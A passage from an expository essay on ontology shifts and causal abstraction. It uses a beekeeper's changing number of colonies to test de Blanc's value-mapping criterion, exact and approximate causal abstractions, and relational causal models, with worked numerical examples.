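De Blanc's criterion would base this choice on prediction. Suppose the keeper's only instrument shows the total score of all colonies in the valley, which is now 18. Only old states with a total of 18 match that reading exactly, so the observation terms favour a translated value of 18. If she instead has an instrument in each of the original three hives, the readings are 6, 4 and 3, and the same terms favour 13. The transition terms may favour a different map, but they also measure only predictive accuracy. Moving her instruments shouldn't change how much she values a colony.

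The criterion can also fail to choose any map. Four colonies with scores of 9 have a total of 36, while the old model allows at most 30. With the first instrument, the old model gives a reading of 36 zero probability under every map, so the divergence is always infinite. Adding a little random error to the old model's readings would make the divergences finite, but the choice of map might then depend on the kind of error.

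De Blanc presents his method as ad hoc and intends it to open the discussion. He notes that it is impractical for large models, and he leaves continuous models and changes to an agent's sensors to later work. He also suggests using a single model in which only some states have utilities and having the agent generalise from those to the rest. The keeper is in this position if her model allows for four colonies but she has only evaluated valleys with three. De Blanc lists how to generalise among the remaining difficult philosophical problems.

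## What causal abstraction over fixed variables can and cannot express

De Blanc's method picks the best match between two models, even if the best match is poor. Causal abstraction offers a test for whether a match is good enough. A coarse model passes if it gives the same predictions about the effects of actions as the detailed model. If the keeper's colony model passed this test against the biologist's bee model, she could keep using it to choose actions, and her old values would still apply. But the usual definitions connect one fixed list of variables to another, so it isn't obvious that they can cover a swarm.

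### Two routes to the same result

Suppose the keeper's three colonies pollinate two orchards, A and B, whose crops in crates are

- A = 2h₁ + h₂
- B = h₂ + 2h₃

When the colonies' health scores are 6, 6 and 3, orchard A yields 18 crates and orchard B yields 12. A fruit dealer wants a simpler model with two variables, the total health H and the total crop F. Each point of health adds two crates, whichever colony it belongs to, so his equation is F = 2H.

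Two maps connect the models. The state map τ turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up the scores and the crops. The intervention map ω does the same for interventions, such as turning do(h₁ = 6, h₂ = 6, h₃ = 5) into do(H = 17).

We can predict the effect of that intervention in two ways. We can intervene in the detailed model, which gives crops of 18 and 16, and then apply τ to get H = 17 and F = 34. Or we can apply ω first and set H = 17 in the dealer's model, which also gives F = 34. The result is the same whether we intervene or abstract first.

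Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if this holds for every allowed intervention i. When the models involve chance, the probability distributions have to match:

τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. First, every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that there is some way to carry it out. Second, if one detailed intervention adds further settings to another, its coarse counterpart must keep all the settings of the other's counterpart. They show that without the second condition, doing nothing in the detailed model could correspond to an intervention in the coarse one.

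The equality may hold for some interventions and not others. The keeper cannot translate do(h₃ = 5) into the dealer's model, because H could still be anything from 5 to 25. The dealer's model also relies on every colony having the same total effect on the crops. If colony 3 added five crates per point to orchard B instead of two, scores of 6, 6 and 5 would yield 49 crates, while 7, 7 and 3 would yield 43. Both sets add up to 17, so do(H = 17) would have no single effect.

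### Stricter definitions

*Abstracting Causal Models* argues that exact transformations are too permissive and develops a series of stricter definitions. Each definition in the table keeps the requirements of those above it.

| Definition | Added requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | The two routes agree for every probability distribution over the detailed model's background conditions | Unrelated models that match only because each has a single background condition with positive probability |
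| τ-abstraction | τ reaches every coarse state, and τ alone determines ω | Two different models that each count as an abstraction of the other |
| Strong τ-abstraction | Every possible coarse intervention has a detailed counterpart, and the models agree about all of them | Coarse variables that one can only set together |
| Constructive τ-abstraction | Each coarse variable has its own cluster of detailed variables | Coarse variables that share a detailed variable |

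In a τ-abstraction, the states that a detailed intervention leaves possible determine its coarse counterpart. If τ maps these to exactly the coarse states in which H = 17, the counterpart is do(H = 17). A modeller therefore cannot hide a mismatch by choosing a convenient ω.

The dealer's model is constructive because the three scores form one cluster and the two crops another. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where advertisements affect everyone in a group the same way. The coarse model replaces the 99 votes with three subtotals. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive if they meet a few technical conditions.

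### No place for a fourth colony

There is a simple argument that none of these definitions can handle a changing number of objects. τ takes an assignment of values to one list of variables and returns an assignment of values to another. If the coarse list is h₁, h₂, h₃, then τ returns three numbers for every state of the bees, even after colony 2 has swarmed, and like de Blanc's map it can't return a fourth.

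Two other definitions also require someone to specify the detailed and coarse variables before mapping between them. The review *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) describes one that starts from a map between the causal graphs of the two models. The definition in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) maps the relevant detailed variables onto the coarse variables, so each coarse variable must have at least one detailed variable mapped to it.

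A program, rather than a person, might choose the variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes research that aims to learn causal variables from raw data without full information about how many there should be. Such a program could learn that a valley needs three colony variables, but a model with exactly three will still have three after the swarm.

Even a coarse model with no variables for individual colonies may depend on how many there are. Suppose the dealer uses averages instead of totals. The average score is 5 and the average crop per orchard is 15 crates, so he writes

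average crop = 3 × average health.

The factor of 3 is an/m, where a = 2 is the number of crates per point of health, n = 3 is the number of colonies and m = 2 is the number of orchards. After the swarm, the average score is 4.5, so his equation predicts 13.5 crates per orchard. If the new colony also adds two crates per point, the right answer is 18 per orchard, or 36 in total. The equation for totals, F = 2H, was only as accurate as his with three colonies, but it gives the right total with four.

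### Bees that change colony

Even if the coarse model has a variable ready for the new colony, a constructive abstraction has to put each bee's variables from the biologist's model in a single cluster. Suppose bee 17 lives in colony 2 until it leaves with the swarm. If its variables are in the cluster for colony 2, they can't contribute to the new colony's score, although bee 17 now lives there.

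A τ-abstraction doesn't require separate clusters, because τ can use the whole state of the valley to compute every score. But sharing variables restricts which interventions the coarse model permits. Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with a picture of 100 × 100 black or white pixels. The coarse model records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. These halves share a quarter of the picture, so the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. Setting one count therefore limits the values the other can take, so the model permits interventions only on both counts together.

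The keeper would have a similar problem with scores that depend on the same bees, because fixing the state of colony 2 also fixes which bees are unavailable to colony 4.

The problem comes from assigning a variable to each bee. The biologist could assign variables to places instead, and record how many bees of each age are on each comb in each hive. The combs in hive 2 then form one cluster, and those in an empty hive next to it form another. When a swarm moves from hive 2 to the empty hive, the values in both clusters change, but no variable moves between them. This works as long as colonies stay where they are, but not if the keeper wants to follow a colony that moves from the old oak to the chapel roof.

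### Two valleys with the same summary

The keeper could record only the number of colonies, N, and their total score, T, with no variable for any individual colony. These two variables can describe a valley with three colonies or with thirty, but they discard information about the individual colonies.

Suppose the colonies in one valley have scores of 5 and 5, and those in another have scores of 9 and 1. Both valleys have N = 2 and T = 10, so τ sends them to the same coarse state, but only the second has a colony below 2. If the keeper cares about this difference, no value function on N and T can represent her values, because it has to give both valleys the same number. Adding the average doesn't help, since it is 5 in both.

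This is separate from whether the coarse model predicts well. Suppose the crops depend only on T. A model with N, T and the crop could then predict the crop correctly in both valleys and still be unable to distinguish a valley the keeper likes from one she doesn't.

### Removing one of three colonies

The same loss of information makes some interventions ambiguous. Suppose the valley has colonies with scores of 6, 6 and 3, and somebody asks what the total score would be if it had only two colonies. In the coarse model this is do(N = 2). The total is 12 if the weak colony is removed and 9 if one of the strong colonies is removed. The coarse model has only one intervention for these two cases, so it can't predict both correctly.

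Cholesterol research once had this problem. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that researchers assigned patients to diets that changed their total cholesterol, and that some trials found raising it led to more heart disease while others found it led to less. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. On the view they report, LDL is harmful and HDL protective, so two diets could raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

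Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the requirement that rules out such cases the abstract invariance condition. It requires that, under fixed background conditions, the detailed model's equations give results that are the same after abstraction for any two detailed states that τ sends to the same coarse state. In the valley, suppose the survival of each colony is a yes-or-no variable and the scores 6, 6 and 3 are background. The survival patterns (yes, yes, no) and (no, yes, yes) both give N = 2, but the totals are 12 and 9, so the condition fails.

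The condition is hard to check because we rarely know all the equations of the detailed model. Xia and Bareinboim also think people will often want a lossy summary anyway, to make a problem manageable. They therefore interpret a coarse intervention as a random choice among its detailed versions.

Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Insurers approve 90% of claims under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and a data scientist puts them in one category. The effect of "buy a cheap plan" is ambiguous, so she weights the two plans by how often each company sells them. When the first company sells a cheap plan, it is plan 1 in 80% of cases, which gives an approval rate of

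0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The second company has the opposite preference, and its rate is 0.26.

A hard intervention in the coarse model, which sets a variable to one value, becomes a soft intervention in the detailed model, which draws the value from a distribution. The detail that the coarse model omits becomes part of its background noise. If interventions are read this way, Xia and Bareinboim can use the full detailed model to construct a coarse model that agrees with it on every question about the coarse variables, including questions about what would have happened.

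However, the causal diagram may need more arrows. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the coarse model, the company also affects approval among people with cheap plans, because it affects how likely they are to have plan 1. The coarse diagram therefore needs a direct arrow from company to approval.

Here is how this would work for the bees. Suppose that when exactly one colony dies in a cold winter, it is the weak one with a probability of 0.8 and each strong one with a probability of 0.1. When a flood takes one colony, all three are equally likely to be the victim. The expected total after do(N = 2) is then

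- 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 9 = 11.4 in a year with a cold winter
- 1/3 × 12 + 2/3 × 9 = 10 in a year with a flood

The coarse diagram needs an arrow from the kind of year to the total score, even though the year affects the total only by determining which colony dies.

These numbers apply to colonies lost in the usual way. They don't apply if the keeper sells a colony, since she can choose which one. If she sells the weak colony, the total will be 12, and if a buyer insists on a strong one, it will be 9. Xia and Bareinboim say that there are many ways to choose the distribution, and for a deliberate removal the one that describes past deaths may be the wrong choice. Randomizing also doesn't help with a value such as "no colony below 2", because the coarse state N = 2, T = 10 still doesn't determine whether the valley satisfies it.

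### How far off a coarse model may be

One could also accept some error. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. It discusses a climate model that uses one variable to summarise winds across the equatorial Pacific and another to summarise sea temperatures there. The model predicts El Niño, a period of unusually warm water, but not perfectly.

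The error is the largest distance between the coarse results of the two routes from a detailed intervention, taken over all allowed interventions and background conditions. Computing it requires choosing a distance between coarse states and matching the background conditions of the two models as well as possible. If the error is at most α, the coarse model is a τ-α approximate abstraction. When α is zero, this reduces to the exact definition.

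For the valley with scores of 6, 6 and 3, the best single prediction of the total after do(N = 2) is 10.5, which is off by 1.5 whichever colony is removed. The error can be larger in other valleys with three colonies. If the scores are 10, 10 and 0, removing one colony leaves a total of 20 or 10, so any single prediction is off by at least 5 in one case.

The worst case may be too pessimistic. Beckers and colleagues note that superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could produce an average of 70°F, but a person who sets the room to 70°F doesn't usually have to consider this. If the heater has a fan, a fairly even temperature is far more likely. They therefore let the modeller specify an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed version of a coarse intervention, and they average the error over it. After a cold winter, a prediction of 12 is right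 with probability 0.8 and too high by 3 otherwise, so the expected error is only 0.6.

The user chooses the distance and can give zero weight to a variable they don't care about. This makes approximate abstraction flexible, but it still only compares states described by the same coarse list of variables. Before it can compare a state with three scores to a state with four, somebody has to put both on a common list. And since the valleys with scores of (5, 5) and (9, 1) have the same N and T, the distance between them is zero, even if the keeper values them differently. A small error shows that the coarse model predicts its own variables well, but the model may still have lost information that matters to her.

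### An epidemic with a fixed population

Agent-based simulators are a natural place to look for abstractions that cover a changing population, because they model each person, animal or firm separately, while policymakers usually care about totals. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) describe *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* as the first work to link such simulators to causal abstraction.

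Their case study is an epidemic on a square grid. Each cell holds one agent, who is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step, a susceptible agent catches the disease from each infected neighbour with probability α. Infected agents may recover, and recovered agents may become susceptible again. The coarse model has three variables, one for the number of agents in each state, and τ computes them by counting the agents. A lockdown sets α to zero for five steps.

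The counts cannot predict the epidemic exactly, because the spread also depends on who is next to whom. Suppose two agents are infected, everyone else is susceptible and the edges of the grid are far away. If the two are adjacent, they have six susceptible neighbours in total, so the expected number of new infections is 6α. If they are far apart, they have eight, and the expected number is 8α. The counts are the same in both cases, so abstract invariance fails here too.

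Dyer and colleagues therefore look for a coarse model with a low average error. They choose τ by hand, and train the coarse model and part of ω together on runs of the simulator. They try three kinds of coarse model: a standard set of differential equations for epidemics, a neural network, and a combination of the two. They train each kind with and without lockdowns in the data.

Leaving lockdowns out of the training data multiplied the combined model's mean squared error by 5.5 on tests that included them. The factor was 14 for the neural network alone and 2.7 for the equations alone. In one run, the combined model trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, when in the simulator it reduced them. But adding lockdowns to the training data increased the error on tests without them, by a factor of 1.4 for the combined model and 4.2 for the equations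 alone.

So a coarse model can fit ordinary runs well and still be badly wrong about an intervention it has never seen. Dyer and colleagues also point out that the average error can be low even when the error on a rare intervention is large. If removing a colony is rare in the keeper's data, a low average error gives her little reason to trust the model's prediction about removing one.

The population in this study never changes, since the three counts always add up to the number of cells. If agents could be born or die, the coarse model could still use the same three counts as its variables, but they would no longer have to add up to a fixed number.

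### Padding the list and counting by type

A defender of fixed variables has two good replies to this argument. One is to add empty slots and existence markers to the coarse list. With five slots, τ has a place for the fourth and fifth colonies. The valleys with scores of (5, 5) and (9, 1) become different states, and the ambiguous removal becomes two interventions, one emptying the slot of a strong colony and the other emptying the slot of the weak colony.

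Even with padding, bees can change clusters, so the abstraction may still not be constructive. τ also needs a rule for assigning each new colony to a slot. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that relabelling a model's variables always gives an exact transformation, so the choice of labels makes no causal difference. The value function still has to pass the relabelling test, however.

The other reply is that a summary needs to keep only the information that matters. If the keeper cares only about the total score, τ can merge (5, 5) with (9, 1) without losing anything she needs. If she also cares whether any colony scores below 2, she can add the lowest score to her summary.

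A summary that is enough to evaluate a valley may not be enough to predict what happens to it. The total is all she needs to compare 12 with 9, but she can't predict from the total alone which of the two a removal will produce. She needs a summary that is enough for both evaluation and prediction.

A fixed set of variables often works for any number of colonies. Health scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, so one such set is the eleven variables c₀, c₁, ..., c₁₀, where cₖ is the number of colonies with a score of k. This extends counting susceptible, infected and recovered agents. The scores 5 and 5 give c₅ = 2, while 9 and 1 give c₉ = 1 and c₁ = 1. The total score is the sum of k × cₖ, and no colony scores below 2 exactly when c₀ + c₁ = 0. Every value that depends only on the collection of scores, such as the total, the average, the minimum or any measure of inequality, is a function of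 these eleven counts.

The counts also remove the ambiguity about which colony is removed. In the valley with scores of 6, 6 and 3, do(c₃ = 0) removes the weak colony and leaves a total score of 12, and do(c₆ = 1) removes a strong colony and leaves 9. It doesn't matter which strong colony is removed, because both have the same score.

But the counts record only the colonies' scores. If the keeper wants to give extra weight to the colony in the old oak, or to count only the original three colonies, she has to add that property and count each combination of score and property separately. Relations between colonies are harder to include. In the epidemic, she can record that a colony is next to a diseased one, but to predict how the disease spreads she may need to know where all the others are. And if scores are continuous, she would need infinitely many counts.

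### When the objection is correct

A value function on the coarse states can represent the keeper's values if and only if τ never merges two detailed states that she values differently. When this condition holds, the function gives each coarse state the value shared by all the detailed states that τ sends to it. A coarse intervention has a single definite result if and only if all its detailed versions lead to the same coarse result under the same background conditions. Neither condition involves the number of colonies. A fixed list of variables can meet both while that number varies, and can fail both while it stays the same, as total cholesterol did.

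The number matters in itself when it has no upper limit and the coarse list has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values. Beckers and colleagues assume finitely many variables and values, and Xia and Bareinboim also assume finite ranges. A model with such a list has only finitely many states, so it can't have a separate state for every possible number of colonies in a valley, or represent a total that grows without limit.

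These assumptions aren't part of every definition. Rubenstein and colleagues allow infinitely many variables, and one of their theorems uses a variable for every time step in a process without beginning or end. Beckers and Halpern require only that each variable has at least one possible value, so their definition permits a coarse model with a single variable M whose value is the whole collection of scores, however many there are. M is {6, 6, 3} before the swarm and {6, 4, 3, 5} afterwards. All the biologist's variables belong to the one cluster for M, so it doesn't matter that bees change colony.

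This shows that a fixed list of variables can in principle express any value that depends on the scores of however many colonies there are. But the keeper can intervene only on the whole collection. She can set M to {6, 6, 5}, but the model has no separate intervention that improves the weak colony and no separate equation for how that colony responds to being fed.

So the objection is correct in a narrower case, when each colony must have its own variable, with its own equation and interventions, and the number of colonies has no limit. A finite list of variables cannot meet both demands. Ejaz and Bareinboim's relational causal models can give each colony its own variable in valleys of any finite size, because they generate a new list for each skeleton. But an action that adds a colony then changes the list itself, which do(X = x) was not designed to do.

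## What it means to intervene by creating or removing an object

In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) draw a causal model as boxes and wires. Each wire carries the value of a variable, and each box is a mechanism that computes a variable from its causes. In the keeper's first model, the wire for a cold spring branches to four boxes, one for her decision to feed colony 3 and one for the health of each colony.

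An intervention changes the boxes. For example, do(S = 1) replaces the feeding box with one that has no inputs and always gives 1. Lorenz and Tull also allow less drastic changes, such as a new box that feeds colony 3 only if its baseline strength is below 4, or one that feeds it based on a coin toss. An intervention can also remove a box and leave its wire open as an input, which gives what they call an open causal model.

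None of these changes creates a wire for a fourth colony. Lorenz and Tull note that the theory of causal models takes the set of variables as given. They treat transformations between models as a separate, wider notion, and a transformation could turn a model with three colonies into one with four. But many transformations do that, and the resulting models give different predictions. The new wire needs a box that computes its value, and some of the old boxes may need another input. For instance, if the crop of orchard A is 2h₁ + h₂, the equation doesn't determine how much a fourth colony would add.

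### Values, mechanisms, links and objects

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, define two kinds of intervention that go beyond setting a variable's value. A parametric intervention changes the probabilities with which a variable responds to its causes, and a structural intervention changes which variables are its causes. In their example, an insurance company offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. More risk-seeking drivers then take the class, so having taken it is different evidence about a driver than before, although the causes of accidents may stay the same. Wang and colleagues compute bounds on how badly a decision rule could perform under any intervention in a chosen set.

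Here is how these changes would look in the valley:

| What changes | Example | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The keeper feeds colony 3 | S = 1 replaces S = C |
| A mechanism | She buys a richer syrup | h₃ = b₃ − 2C + 3S replaces h₃ = b₃ − 2C + 2S |
| A causal link | She insulates hive 3 against the cold | h₃ = b₃ + 2S, so C no longer affects h₃ |
| The set of objects | She brings in a fourth colony | New variables and equations, and perhaps new inputs to old equations |

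The rows overlap a little, since do(S = 1) also cuts the link from the spring to the feeding. But only the last row needs variables that the model doesn't have. Both of Wang and colleagues' kinds of intervention keep the same variables, so a guarantee that covered every intervention of both kinds would still not cover the arrival of another colony.

A model that describes objects and relations may have the same limit. *Lifted Causal Inference in Relational Domains* (Luttermann, Hartwig and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company with four employees. One rule covers the competence of every employee, and the company's revenue depends on how many of them are competent, not on which ones. If the company sends one employee, Bob, on a training course, the model has to treat him separately, but it can still treat the other three as a group. This saves a great deal of computing time, which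 the paper demonstrates with up to 4,096 employees. However, the list of employees in each model is finite and fixed, so an intervention can represent training Bob but not hiring a fifth person.

### Three ways to add a colony

If the keeper's model has an empty slot for a fourth colony, she can add the colony by setting its existence marker to 1, written do(e₄ = 1). Where the colony comes from depends on which variable she sets. In the earlier model with e₄ = W and h₂ = 6 − 2W, making colony 2 swarm (W = 1) gives scores of 6, 4, 3 and 5, for a total of 18. Setting e₄ = 1 directly while W stays at 0 gives 6, 6, 3 and 5, for a total of 20, because no bees leave colony 2. Setting e₄ directly could therefore represent buying a colony from another valley, but not colony 2 swarming.

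The same intervention has no effect if slot 4 is already full. "Add one more colony" therefore refers to different interventions depending on which slots are full, and the keeper needs a rule for finding an empty one.

She could instead use a variable N for the number of colonies and set N = 4. She then has to distinguish creating a fourth colony from observing one. Suppose forage is good in half the years. The probability of four colonies is 0.8 in good years and 0.2 in poor ones, and otherwise there are three. The average score is 6 in good years and 4 in poor ones, whatever the number of colonies.

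If the keeper observes four colonies, the year is good with probability 0.8, so she expects a total of 4 × 5.6 = 22.4. If she observes three, she expects 3 × 4.4 = 13.2, which is 9.2 points less. But setting N doesn't improve the forage, so the expected total is 4 × 5 = 20 under do(N = 4) and 3 × 5 = 15 under do(N = 3). Creating the fourth colony therefore adds only 5 points. Luttermann and colleagues criticise earlier work on decisions in relational models for treating actions as observations, and the keeper would make the same mistake if she expected creating the colony to add 9.2 points.

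Setting N = 4 is also ambiguous between "a valley with four colonies" and "this valley with one more". Suppose her three colonies have unusually good queens and score 9, 9 and 6. If the model draws all four scores afresh, with an average of 5, the expected total is 20. If it keeps the three colonies as they are and adds an average one, the total is 24 + 5 = 29. The second reading requires a counterfactual calculation, which holds the background conditions of the existing colonies fixed. Setting N to a lower number doesn't determine which colony to remove, a problem that also arose in the coarse models.

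The third option is to replace the skeleton (the list of objects and relations) and apply the same general rules to the new one. This needs neither an empty slot nor a variable for the number of colonies. Ejaz and Bareinboim have worked out the most detailed theory of how such rules carry over from one skeleton to another.

### One set of rules for many scenes

A model of this kind starts with a schema, which lists the types of objects, the types of relations between them, and the attributes of each type. In Ejaz and Bareinboim's main example, the objects are signals, pedestrians and cars. A signal can control a pedestrian or a car, and a pedestrian can be in a car's path. Each type has one attribute. A signal shows "walk" or "drive", a pedestrian crosses or waits, and a car brakes or keeps going.

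The rules apply to any scene with objects of these types:

- A signal shows "walk" with a probability of 0.3.
- A pedestrian crosses if all the signals that control them show "walk", and otherwise waits. With a probability of 0.4, they do the opposite.
- A car brakes if at least one signal that controls it shows "walk" or at least one pedestrian in its path is crossing, and otherwise keeps going. With a probability of 0.2, it does the opposite.

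"All" and "at least one" are the aggregators here, and neither depends on the order of the signals or pedestrians.

The skeleton supplies the particular objects. Skeleton A has one signal, two pedestrians and two cars. The signal controls car 1 and both pedestrians, but not car 2. Both pedestrians are in the path of car 1, but only pedestrian 2 is in the path of car 2.

Applying the rules to this skeleton gives what Ejaz and Bareinboim call the ground model. It has five variables, one for each object, each with its own random noise. The equation for car 1 takes the signal and both pedestrians as inputs. The equation for car 2 takes pedestrian 2 and an empty collection of signals. Since "at least one" is false for an empty collection, only pedestrian 2 and the noise affect whether car 2 brakes.

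Interventions in the ground model work as usual. If a police officer makes pedestrian 1 cross, car 1 brakes with probability 0.8, whatever the signal shows. The ground model must not contain causal cycles, but the general rules may look circular. For instance, a rule could make each car's braking depend on the braking of the car ahead. This creates no cycle in the ground model because two cars can't each be behind the other.

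### Data from old scenes do not determine new ones

Suppose we have unlimited data on skeleton A and want to predict skeleton C, in which two signals control car 1. No car in skeleton A has more than one signal, so the data can't distinguish the braking rule above from the earlier alternative, which replaces "at least one signal" with "an odd number of signals". For car 1 in skeleton C, the two rules can give different braking probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

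The predicted effects of interventions can differ too. In another of Ejaz and Bareinboim's examples, the alternative model reverses the car's decision whenever two or more of its signals show "walk". Suppose somebody makes both pedestrians in front of car 1 cross. The original model gives a braking probability of 0.8. In the alternative, both signals show "walk" with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the probability is

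0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.746.

Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that every model has such a rival, for any schema, any set of source skeletons and any target skeleton whose structure differs from that of every source skeleton. The two models' predictions for the target differ even under passive observation.

The proof uses the fact that a logical sentence can completely describe a finite skeleton. For skeleton A, the sentence would state that the scene contains exactly one signal, two pedestrians and two cars, and which relations hold between them. The alternative model follows the original rules unless the sentence describing the target is true, in which case it determines one attribute differently. Both models apply the same rules to all objects of a type in every scene, so sharing rules between objects doesn't solve the problem.

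The theorem means that the data can't exclude such an alternative without further assumptions, even though it may be very implausible. Few people would believe, for example, that cars behave differently when a scene contains exactly seven pedestrians. Ejaz and Bareinboim note that machine-learning systems may still generalise well in practice, because they rely on assumptions such as smoothness.

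A second theorem shows that, even for a single skeleton, complete observational data on a scene can't determine the effects of every intervention in it if some type of object has at least two attributes. The alternative model here has a rule that compares an attribute's actual value with the value its own equation would give. These values always match when nobody intervenes, so the rule behaves normally in the data but differently under an intervention.

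### Assumptions that make prediction possible

To predict a new scene, Ejaz and Bareinboim add a relational causal graph. It specifies which attributes affect which others, through which relations, and where unobserved common causes may exist. It can also specify the aggregators.

Given the graph, an old car's braking probabilities carry over to a new car under two conditions. Neither car's braking may share an unobserved cause with another variable. The old car must also have been able to face every combination of inputs that the new one can face, and each combination must have positive probability in the data. In skeleton C, car 2 has one signal and two pedestrians, just like car 1 in skeleton A, so the old data determine how likely car 2 is to brake for each state of the signal and the pedestrians.

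Car 1 in skeleton C has two signals, and no car in skeleton A does. If the graph leaves open how signals combine, the data from skeleton A don't determine car 1's behaviour. But if the graph specifies "at least one" as the aggregator, two signals that show "walk" have the same effect as one, and those data are enough.

Predicting the effect of an intervention may also require adjusting for a common cause. Suppose someone makes both pedestrians in front of car 2 cross. In ordinary data, pedestrians cross more often when the signal shows "walk", and the signal also affects the car directly. The predicted braking probability is therefore the average of the probabilities for the two signal states, weighted 0.3 for "walk" and 0.7 for "drive".

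### Tests on simulated traffic

Ejaz and Bareinboim tested the approach with neural networks. Their relational model has one network for each attribute and reuses it for every object, so the same network computes braking for every car. They trained the model on skeletons A, B and C separately, and on A and B together, with 10,000 simulated samples from each skeleton. They then asked how likely each car in skeleton C was to brake if somebody made all the pedestrians in its path cross.

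They compared it with two causal models that ignored some or all of the relations, and two networks that had no causal model and predicted braking from the numbers of nearby signals and pedestrians. As a benchmark, they also trained a model on skeleton C itself, with full knowledge of its structure.

When the data determined the answer, the relational model's mean squared error, averaged over ten random seeds, was often about a hundredth of the alternatives'. The model often matched the benchmark even when it had never seen skeleton C. One of the non-causal networks did well on car 3, but for that car, observing a pedestrian crossing and making a pedestrian cross give the same probability.

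The relational model did badly on car 1, the car with two signals, when it was trained only on skeleton A. The researchers had deliberately given the model no aggregators. Adding data from skeleton B restored its accuracy. In general, the model succeeded when a car's surroundings matched those in the training data or were smaller, and failed when they were larger, as the theory predicts.

Ejaz and Bareinboim also tested whether the method can detect when the data don't determine an answer. It fits the data twice, once with the answer as high as possible and once with it as low as possible. If the two answers agree, the data determine the answer. They trained it on a scene with two cars and asked about one with three. The gap between the two answers shrank to about zero for the effect of one car on another, and stayed large for an effect within a single car, where there was an unobserved common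 cause. Both results were correct, but the first case was fairly easy because their proof shows that the first car has no effect on the other.

A larger test used training scenes with up to 50 objects and target scenes with up to 75. The error stayed low, but the researchers had kept the number of objects related to each car or pedestrian similar. So a model may handle many more objects in total but still fail if one car gets a second signal. Using the wrong aggregator can also reduce accuracy, which fell substantially when the true rule depended on a count and the model assumed a majority vote. The opposite mistake did little harm, because one can work out the majority from the counts.

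All of these scenes were simulated, and the main tests gave the model the correct causal graph. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often those assumptions hold in real traffic or a real valley.

### An action that changes the skeleton

Ejaz and Bareinboim's rules cover many skeletons, but their definitions include no action that changes one skeleton into another. An intervention sets attributes in the ground model of a given skeleton. Even a counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened in an observed scene, stays within that scene's skeleton. One can use the rules to predict what happens at a junction with two signals, but asking what would have happened at an observed one-signal junction if it had had a second signal requires an addition to the theory.

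We can still use the rules to compare skeletons, and this shows that removing an object may differ from setting any of its attributes. Suppose someone takes the signal out of skeleton A. By the usual convention in logic, "all" is true for an empty collection, so the pedestrians behave as if they had a "walk" signal. But "at least one" is false, so car 1 behaves as if its own signal showed "drive". The rules give these probabilities:

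| State of the signal | Each pedestrian crosses | Car 1 brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Set to "walk" | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Set to "drive" | 0.4 | 0.584 |
| Removed | 0.6 | 0.704 |

With the signal removed, the probability that at least one pedestrian crosses is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so car 1 brakes with probability 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.704. No setting of the signal has this effect. The accuracy of the prediction depends on whether the rules were meant to cover junctions without signals. A modeller who had only thought about junctions with signals might have chosen "all" without considering the case with no signals.

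An action can also change the relations without changing the objects. Another of Ejaz and Bareinboim's examples has 100 students in 50 pairs of friends. A student gets high grades with a probability of 0.7 if both friends receive tutoring, and 0.3 otherwise. If a school tutors one student in each pair, the average probability stays at 0.3. A model that left out friendship would predict 0.5, because it would assign each tutored student a probability of 0.7.

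Now suppose the school rearranged the friendships so that tutored students were friends with each other. Half of the students would then have a probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, for an average of 0.5, without the school adding any students or tutoring. Because friendships belong to the skeleton, do(X = x) can't describe this action.

One way around the limit is to include potential objects in the skeleton from the start and give each an existence marker as an attribute. The rules then have to match each marker with the attributes of the same object. Ejaz and Bareinboim describe a similar case in which a car brakes for a pedestrian who is visible and is either crossing or looks alert. Suppose one pedestrian is visible but neither crossing nor alert, while another is crossing but hidden. The car should keep going, but it would brake if its rule checked separately for a visible pedestrian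 and a crossing one. Their models avoid this mistake by letting a rule use several attributes of one object together, and existence could be treated the same way as visibility. But this approach again requires a fixed list of slots, which limits how many colonies there can be.

### Adding a fourth colony

The other way is to define an action that replaces one skeleton with another and to specify what carries over. Suppose the keeper buys a colony and puts it in an empty hive. The new colony's health score will be 2, 5 or 8 with equal probability, and the existing colonies score 6, 6 and 3.

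If the colonies don't affect each other, the expected total rises from 15 to 20. But the valley may have too little forage for four. Suppose crowding costs every colony one point, including the new one:

| Health of the new colony before crowding | Total without crowding | Total with crowding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 13 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 |
| 8 | 23 | 19 |
| Expected value | 20 | 16 |

With crowding, the new colony adds 4 points on average but lowers the others' combined contribution by 3, so the expected gain is only 1. The total also has a one-in-three chance of falling below 15.

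The keeper can't work out which column is right from records of valleys with at most three colonies, because two rules would fit those records equally well: one without crowding, and one that subtracts a point from every colony once there are more than three. As with the car with two signals, she would need data from comparable cases, which here are valleys with four colonies.

She can get these numbers from an existence marker, a number variable or a change of skeleton, provided that she supplies the same details each time. A complete description of the action has to specify:

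- what type of object it adds, and how many
- how the new object is related to the others, such as which orchards its bees can reach and which colonies they compete with
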